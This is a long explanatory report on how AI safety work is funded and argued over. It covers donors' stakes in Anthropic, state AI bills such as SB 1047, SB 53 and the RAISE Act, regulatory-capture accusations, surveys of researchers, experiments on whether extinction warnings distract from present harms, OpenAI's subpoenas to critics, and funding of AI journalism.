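People in AI safety disagree most over whether anyone should be building more powerful AI at all. Yudkowsky expects catastrophe because he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence made with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping the race through global coordination that would bind every relevant company and government. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, but his company still builds frontier models. The usual defence is that someone will build them anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to do it.

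The same people have funded both sides. Moskovitz and Tallinn have each put money into both Yudkowsky's institute and Anthropic. Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021 and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A donor might fund both sides because he is unsure which is right, or because he wants a safer company in the race if he can't stop it.

The two sides have not had equal funding, however. Ahmed told Overthink that people who want to stop development until there are proper safeguards are "not particularly well funded". Some critics inside the movement say that Open Philanthropy's circle prefers to work with AI companies and national security officials, while Tallinn's money has gone to groups that want to restrict dangerous development. MIRI doesn't fit this contrast neatly because Open Philanthropy funded it, although most of that money came before MIRI gave up technical research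 for public communication and policy in 2024.

### Open weights and SB 1047

Another dispute is over whether companies should publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Once they are published, anyone can run the model, study it or strip out its safeguards, and the company can't take them back. Supporters say that outside researchers need this access and that secrecy leaves too much power with a few firms. Opponents fear that criminals will use it. Even Ahmed, a critic of the safety movement, told Overthink that some open models would readily explain how to commit crimes, which made OpenAI's look relatively safe. Musk says he required OpenAI to be open source, a condition many safety researchers would now consider reckless for the strongest models.

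California's SB 1047 divided grantees as well as donors. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans, and exposed them to lawsuits over some catastrophic harms. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, co-sponsored it. OpenAI, a former Open Philanthropy grantee, opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

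OpenAI's opposition shows that a donor keeps little control over a grantee that has found richer backers. It is weaker evidence about small nonprofits that would close without their main funder.

### Working for the companies

The careers service 80,000 Hours has listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as ways to reduce the danger from AI. The argument for taking such a job is that these companies have the most advanced models, and safety methods are useful only if the people who build AI adopt them. The argument against is that safety staff make a company look responsible and may help it build better products.

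There is some evidence for both arguments. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training models on human judgments of their answers, which made models better behaved and much easier to sell. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on the technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become a normal part of making AI products.

People often cite OpenAI's Superalignment team as a warning. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team the following May, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike then joined Anthropic, so he was evidently still willing to work for an AI company.

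Habryka is one of those who have. He has said that Anthropic's people think carefully and try hard, but that the company's likely effect on the world is far from what he would wish. He was more positive about Google DeepMind's alignment team, which he thought took the hard part of the problem more seriously. Muehlhauser, at Open Philanthropy, has himself written that leading AI companies are creating enormous risks and that their precautions are inadequate. (Whether the donors' investments soften that view is a separate matter.)

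These people disagree about what to do, and some of them take money from people they disagree with. That rules out a simple form of donor control, in which grantees repeat their donors' opinions. But researchers can argue fiercely about whether to halt superintelligence and still agree that it is the issue to argue about, so Ahmed's criticism still stands. She accepts that the community is "very divided" on regulation, but says it ignores the rules that others have wanted for years, on subjects like hate speech and copyright.

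### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

The three most prominent scientists to warn of AI catastrophe had careers long before AI safety donors existed, which makes them useful cases for checking whether their concern or the funding came first.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Google had paid him for the previous decade and had a lot to lose from his message. Hinton said that recent language models had persuaded him that digital minds might soon be better than ours, partly because many copies can share what each one learns. He also shares the priorities that AI ethics researchers object to. Silva and Oduro recount that he told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing us was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

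Yoshua Bengio is a harder case, because Open Philanthropy gave his institute, Mila, a grant in 2017. But Bengio has said that he did not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough until ChatGPT appeared, more than five years later. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Donors have given him more money since, amplifying a view he had already reached. When he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own, in June 2025, its backers included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

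Stuart Russell of Berkeley raised the question earliest, in the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, from the mid-1990s, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. He became much more vocal in the 2010s. In 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million over two years, followed by a larger grant in 2021. Russell depends on the donors more than Hinton does, and his centre has trained many younger researchers. But he can't have got the basic worry from the donors, since Moskovitz was about ten when the textbook came out.

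Three famous men are a small and unusual sample. Other leading scientists have dismissed the danger, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Still, eminent scientists are freer than students to say what they like, and the three in this sample did not need a safety grant to make a living.

### What other AI researchers think

Surveys have covered many researchers whom safety donors don't pay. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher estimates.

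*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Thousands of researchers responded, and the whole safety field had only a few hundred paid jobs until recently, so most of them can't have been living on the donors' grants. But they could have picked up the idea indirectly, from books and conferences that the donors supported. People who worry about extinction may also be keener to answer a survey about it. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, and Ahmed complains that the movement has created its own polling organisations, whose statistics reach the press and policymakers. A survey from a group without such ties would be more persuasive, though anyone can judge from the published questions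 whether the wording was fair.

Self-selection can greatly distort survey answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, three times the figure for the researchers Grace surveyed. The attendees answered a slightly different question more than two years after her survey, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

Interest in AI safety, in a broad sense, was already common when the field was tiny. In a 2016 survey, 47% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a similar survey, found that 68% did, though the two surveys may have defined safety differently. The later questionnaire described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which someone could support without fearing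 extinction.

In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied at 21.6%. Safety donors have paid for a lot of work on weapons and dangerous capabilities, but the experts were about as likely to choose concentrated power and disinformation, which AI ethics researchers have warned about for years.

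## Do the funders gain from the rules they support?

Moskovitz and Tallinn both bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, and both pay for groups that want governments to regulate AI. Critics combine these facts into an argument about motive:

1. The donors own part of a leading AI company.
2. Licences and compulsory safety tests cost every developer roughly the same, so they hurt small developers most.
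3. Such rules drive off small rivals and make the leading companies' shares more valuable.
4. Lawmakers are more likely to pass these rules if they fear a catastrophe.
5. The donors therefore pay for warnings of catastrophe to protect their investments.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but half of sales for a start-up that sells $10 million. A safety rule could therefore protect big companies. But funders who would gain from the rule don't necessarily support it for that reason, just as a doctor who owns shares in a vaccine maker may recommend vaccines because they work.

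### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made the best-known version of the argument. He borrowed an old comparison from the economics of regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink ruined lives, while bootleggers got rich because the ban removed their legal competitors.

Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* describes "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "bootleggers", who take advantage of the panic (SiliconANGLE, 2023). By bootleggers he mainly meant company heads who wanted regulators to shield them from start-ups and open-source software, but he also included people paid by universities, think tanks or campaign groups to attack AI. He even questioned the Baptists' motives, because he considered their position "a conspiracy theory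 about math and code".

A law could enrich Anthropic's owners even if every donor who supported it sincerely feared extinction. Andreessen also has a financial stake, because his firm could lose money if new rules made it harder for start-ups to operate.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made a narrower accusation in October 2023. He told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source AI. Business Insider reported that he thought the biggest companies hoped to trigger strict regulation.

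Ng had some reason to suspect this. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most powerful models, though he also asked senators not to burden small companies. But Ng was accusing companies, so anyone who extends his accusation to Moskovitz or Tallinn has to show that they wanted the same rules as the companies they had invested in.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

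Some critics, especially in AI ethics, think the warnings help companies even if no licensing law passes, because people worried about a future machine pay less attention to what today's products do. An opinion piece in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested, as one answer, that a company gives up less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with immediate harms. A commentary in Fortune (2024) pointed out that dozens of technology leaders had signed a 2023 warning about extinction, yet none appeared to have slowed down.

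The complaint also appeared in the scientific press. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds gaps. For example, critics sometimes blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment around AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms.

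Three experiments have tested whether the warnings distract the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people online in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

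If extinction warnings distract people, those who read them should have become less worried about immediate harms than the control group. The results were:

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 people | AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May, 3,000 people | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
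| May, 3,000 people | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| June, 4,800 people | AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| June, 4,800 people | AI's ability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| June, 4,800 people | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| June, 4,800 people | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

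The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about Congress or foundations. A participant could rate both kinds of danger nine out of ten, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also can't test motive, because a company might try to distract the public and fail.

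### The donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave it influence over the company. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He also planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected the partnership to achieve more than the money itself.

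Open Philanthropy received no shares in return for its grant to OpenAI. Forbes reported in late 2025 that neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owned a stake in the company. They therefore had no investment in it to protect, although they had sought influence over it.

In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed closer ties through family. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. According to Fortune (2025), Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and five colleagues launched Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

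Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth about $20 billion after the company listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). If Daniela Amodei gives away 80% of her shares, as the co-founders have pledged, she will keep about $4 billion. For several years, her husband helped run the field's largest funder while she had a fortune at stake in Anthropic. That is a serious conflict of interest, even if it never affected a grant.

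In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes that this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move greatly weakens the idea that he supports AI rules to get richer, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. He also held the shares as an ordinary investment during the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024.

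Tallinn's investment paid off for him personally, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) is about how Anthropic made him a billionaire. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons for it:

- Well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest would not have stopped Anthropic.
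- He can give more when he is richer.
- His gifts are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well.

Under the third reason, Tallinn's shares are a kind of insurance that pays out when he thinks the danger is greatest. He admitted that shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, so the money might have come too late if AI had advanced very fast. He also accepted some of the criticism as fair, and said he had hesitated to invest because it might look like approval.

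Bankman-Fried no longer has a stake in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the company's shares for at least $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers, Fortune reported. Musk has the most direct interest of the five because he has his own AI company.

### Who owns Anthropic now?

Anthropic registered its share sale with US regulators in October 2026 and updated the filing in November. The $81 billion listing created fortunes for its co-founders, early employees and investors such as Amazon and Google, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The largest known stakes dwarf Moskovitz's:

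| Owner | Stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | Generally none |
| Google | 13.7% | Generally none |
| The seven co-founders | About 240 million shares each | 50.1% on most matters, through a jointly owned company |
| Menlo and Lightspeed, venture capital firms | About $25 billion each | Ordinary shareholders' votes |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit vehicle | About $500 million in 2025 | Not reported |

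The figures for Amazon and Google are projections from the November filing, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The co-founders' share count comes from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), and the venture firms' stakes come from Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026). Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week on the stock market, so Amazon's and Google's stakes would each be worth more than $200 billion. In September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, $500 million would have bought less than 0.3% of it.

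When a US company lists its shares, its filing must name its directors, its top executives and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Smaller investors usually appear only if they are selling shares in the offering. Such a filing is therefore a poor way to check what Tallinn or Moskovitz still owns, though it is a good guide to who controls Anthropic.

Donors don't seem to control Anthropic. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The co-founders have a majority of the votes on most other questions.

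The filing also counts against the claim that predicting catastrophe is mainly a way to raise a company's value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who is very worried about AI, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Anthropic evidently didn't think that talk of extinction would help sell its shares. A defender of the claim could reply that the warnings are meant for lawmakers, and that investors need reassurance.

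### Rules that exempt small developers

The three best-known state bills mostly exempted small developers, which weakens the argument that safety rules crush small rivals.

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and uses the same computing threshold, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and lawmakers agreed on changes, including a $500 million revenue threshold like California's.

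With a $500 million threshold, the start-up in the earlier example would pay nothing. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its sales, twenty times the share paid by the company with $10 billion. Such a rule could therefore still favour the largest companies over a medium-sized challenger, but it would be poorly suited to driving out start-ups.

Ng's worry about open source is harder to answer with a threshold that exempts small developers. Many start-ups build products on models that Meta and others publish for anyone to use. Under SB 1047, the original developer could remain responsible for a modified copy unless somebody else had spent at least $10 million retraining it. If Meta had stopped publishing its models because of this rule, start-ups that the bill exempted would still have suffered. This is the most convincing version of the capture argument, although the rule would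 have most directly burdened Meta, which is not a small rival.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for almost the opposite reason to Andreessen's complaint. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

### Which companies supported the bills?

Most of the leading AI companies fought SB 1047, the toughest of the three bills, which they should have welcomed if they wanted strict rules to protect themselves from competition.

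| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or European safety agreements instead of separate state rules | Welcomed the final law, but wanted a federal one |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Criticised the June version as too broad; welcomed the final law |
| Google | Opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed |
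| Meta | Opposed | Trade groups it belongs to opposed; Meta called the final law a positive step | Trade groups it belongs to opposed |
| Safety groups | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | Supported |

Google's opposition to SB 1047 is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that financial gain motivates support for AI rules, because Google was protected by its size and already owned a large stake in Anthropic. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. This doesn't fit well with Altman's request for licences a year earlier. He may have sincerely wanted licensing but disliked this bill, or he may have found regulation easier to support before there was a specific bill.

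The companies became more receptive as the bills became milder. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety policies. This looks more like an industry trying to keep its costs down than trying to keep out competitors.

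Anthropic fits the capture story best. It was the friendliest of the four to regulation, and a rule that makes rivals copy what it already does could help it. But its endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of either greed or sincerity, because the law required it to change so little. It was less enthusiastic about stricter bills. In June 2025 co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act partly because he thought it might hurt smaller companies, which is an odd objection from a company that wants regulation to hold back its competitors.

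Safety groups also asked for more than Anthropic wanted. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had Open Philanthropy funding, co-sponsored SB 1047 when the bill still included a new state regulator and allowed the state to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove both provisions, and lawmakers made changes in that direction. If the center had been working to protect Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, we would expect it to have sided with Anthropic from the start.

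The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did have a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the bill. After critics pointed this out, he announced in July 2024 that he was giving up his shares.

Musk supported SB 1047 even though it could have applied to his own company, xAI, and cost it money. That counts against a simple profit motive. But the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, with which he was in a bitter dispute, so his support doesn't prove much about his reasons.

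### Having a conflict and acting on it

A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest when that company appears before her, even if nobody has shown that she would rule unfairly. By that standard, Tallinn has a conflict, Moskovitz had one and still has a weaker one, and Karnofsky had one through his family. They should disclose these interests so that people judging their advice about AI know about them.

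Showing that the funders acted on their conflict of interest would take more evidence, such as a grantee dropping a proposal because it threatened Anthropic. Journalists who investigated fellows, think tanks and student groups reported no such case. Tallinn began giving in 2010 and Moskovitz in 2015, years before either could buy Anthropic shares, which is also evidence against profit as their original motive.

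The shares could still have affected what they funded later, though perhaps not in the way Andreessen suspects. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares. A licensing rule that keeps out a few rivals might raise their value by 2%, or $20 million. A ban on training more powerful models might halve their value, a loss of $500 million. Since he could lose 25 times as much from the ban as he could gain from the licensing rule, his investment would give him a reason to prefer mild rules that let the industry keep growing.

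That fits Williams's complaint about effective altruism's ties to the industry better than it fits Andreessen's. But Tallinn signed the pause letter after investing, and Open Philanthropy's staff may have chosen to work with companies because they thought it would be effective.

Anthropic's employees will have the same conflict if they give to groups that scrutinise the company. Many seem to value the company even more highly than investors do, and before the listing, would-be buyers reportedly had trouble finding employees who would sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Until they sell, employees who wait for a higher price before giving have a financial reason to hope that no government slows Anthropic down.

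## How have these reports been used in political fights since 2024?

Politico continued to report on AI safety funding in 2024, and also covered lobbying by AI safety groups. In March, Brendan Bordelon reported that Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, a group described in the headline as "little-known", was worth about $665 million. That is about twice the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023.

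The gift supports the claim that the field depends on rich donors, though less than its size suggests. The institute spent about $17 million in 2024, under 3% of the gift, so little of the money was reaching researchers or lobbyists in any one year. The gift's main effect was to give the institute enough in reserve to campaign for years without having to please a new donor. By May 2024, InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles political groups, was citing Bordelon's story in its entry on the institute.

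In June 2024 The Guardian published an article headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". The group was Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lighthaven, a $20 million conference venue in a former hotel in Berkeley. The article said that FTX's administrators were demanding almost $5 million that, they alleged, had helped to buy the property, and that events there had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the article's opening, which included these claims.

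The headline conflated these two things. The payment was an allegation by people whose job was to recover money for FTX's creditors. The events took place over the previous year, long after FTX had collapsed, so Bankman-Fried can't have been paying for the speakers. The Guardian corrected errors in the article after publication, but some readers still objected that the headline presented an allegation as fact. Others in effective altruism were annoyed that the argument over errors had drawn attention away from the guest list, which they thought was fair to criticise. Neither the venue nor the guest list has much bearing on AI policy.

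### From ethics researchers to the White House

Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji objected to the donors' money partly because they wanted governments to deal with the harm technology companies were already doing. By 2025, people who wanted fewer rules for the companies were pointing to the same funding.

Some political uses of these reports are easy to trace, such as Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND, which relied on Politico's reporting. It is harder to tell how much the industry did to get such stories written. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a Semafor article, Tani (2025) reports that allies of faster AI development "went to work in the media", trying to show that effective altruists were influencing the Biden administration and Democratic staff in Congress. Tani then mentions Politico's 2023 story about the fellows but doesn't say that those allies supplied it. The fellows'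 jobs and funding would still be real even if they had.

The most powerful person to take up the story was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he replied to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) in Bloomberg.

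Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's position on AI. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. The state bills mostly exempted the start-ups that Sacks said they were damaging, a weakness his charge shares with every other version of the capture argument so far.

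In November Sacks went further and blamed donors for the public's distrust of AI. He described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in which effective altruist billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had paid for a global publicity campaign. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research into the field's funding, which produced the estimate of more than $1 billion. As evidence that the campaign had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

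The poll can't support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics, job markets and much else, and any of these differences could explain the gap between them. A better test would be whether Americans dislike AI for the reasons the donors give. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that they mostly don't, and that people worry instead about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

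Later evidence favours Adelstein. In a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. People did not need safety donors to persuade them of these objections. The donors may still have added to the distrust, since headlines about extinction slightly raised fear of it in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

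Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations and drew a different conclusion, that the field is "a top down one" rather than a grassroots movement. That claim is easier to defend, because the funding is concentrated. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

Weiss-Blatt's list of main donors also left out Musk and Thiel, whom Gebru's essay had criticized. They were the donors with close ties to Trump's movement, so their absence suited Sacks, a Trump official who had been an early executive at PayPal, which Thiel co-founded. But Weiss-Blatt may have left them out simply because Thiel had stopped giving ten years earlier and most of Musk's money had gone to OpenAI.

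The sums claimed also grew. The New York Post reported on a study by the Bull Moose Project, which said that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive. The $5.9 billion is about seven times what Coefficient had committed to AI safety by the end of 2025, so it almost certainly includes spending on global health and other causes.

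The study also reported $611 million in donations to candidates, political nonprofits and AI safety organisations, and said that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Someone reading quickly could think that the Democrats had received all $611 million.

In the same article, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". His nonprofit campaigns against stricter AI rules and doesn't have to disclose its donors. He might be right regardless of who funds him, and so might the people he criticized.

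In August 2026, after leaving his government post, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on his podcast. He was responding to a secondhand claim by another investor, Gavin Baker, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026).

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI acted on a similar suspicion while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. By the time of the trial, he was seeking up to $134 billion in damages and the removal of Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for evidence that either side can use to get documents from outsiders, to several small nonprofits that had criticised the company.

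One was Encode, a group that had campaigned for California's SB 53. OpenAI asked it for any documents about Musk's involvement in its founding, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Another was The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. The group and Johnston each received a 15-page subpoena. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI wanted to know every source of the group's funding, and when and how much each donor gave. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

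Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, said the subpoenas were an ordinary part of the dispute with Musk. He argued that because Encode had sided with Musk early on, OpenAI was entitled to look for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He denied that the company had opposed SB 53 and said it had only commented on how the bill could fit with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that the group's members "actually care about this".

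OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting some of his arguments, and a court might want to know if he had paid for it. That reason doesn't justify asking about every donor to The Midas Project, or about what Johnston had told reporters. A subpoena that broad could have given OpenAI a donor list that no journalist could get from a tax return, and might have scared off supporters who had nothing to do with Musk.

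The subpoenas are evidence of what OpenAI suspected, but not that it was right. The trial didn't settle the matter either, because in May 2026 the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

### Who pays for the reporting?

NBC News was among the outlets that reported on OpenAI's legal demands. OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about the reporter's salary, according to Tani. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays people early in their careers to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, is one of Tarbell's funders. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

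OpenAI was right about the disclosure. NBC should have told readers from the start that a group in the story helped to fund the person writing it. Tani says the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. A missing disclosure is a reason to check a story's facts more carefully, and OpenAI could check these facts best because it had sent the subpoenas.

Tarbell works much like the Horizon fellowship in Congress. The nonprofit chooses and pays the fellows, and the host assigns and supervises their work. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have all hosted them. People familiar with the arrangements at several outlets told Tani that the fellows answered to the newsrooms' editors. Cillian Crosson, who directs Tarbell, said it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles".

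Coefficient Giving, another of Tarbell's funders, also said it had no part in decisions about coverage. But as with Horizon, the choice of fellows can affect coverage even if nobody assigns stories, and the money partly determines how many reporters cover AI full-time.

Tani found that fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. That counts against the idea that they write what their funders want. A stronger test would compare their articles with those of colleagues on the same beat whom Tarbell doesn't pay. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on the subject. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media, whom he asked about the arrangement, declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

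Coefficient's statement to Tani came from its director of communications, Naina Bajekal, who wrote Time's friendly cover profile of William MacAskill in 2022 and later became the magazine's executive editor. Her move to Coefficient shows that the funders and the press that covers them draw on the same small group of people. It is poor evidence that she slanted the profile, particularly since the profile was so open about the movement's dependence on two billionaires.

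Several other outlets that report on this dispute have ties to people in it:

- Transformer, a publication about AI policy, belongs to the Tarbell Center and so shares its funders.
- Semafor, which revealed OpenAI's complaint, had Bankman-Fried as an early investor. It also took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.
- Axios, which has reported on OpenAI's grants to local news, has itself taken money from OpenAI to open local newsrooms.

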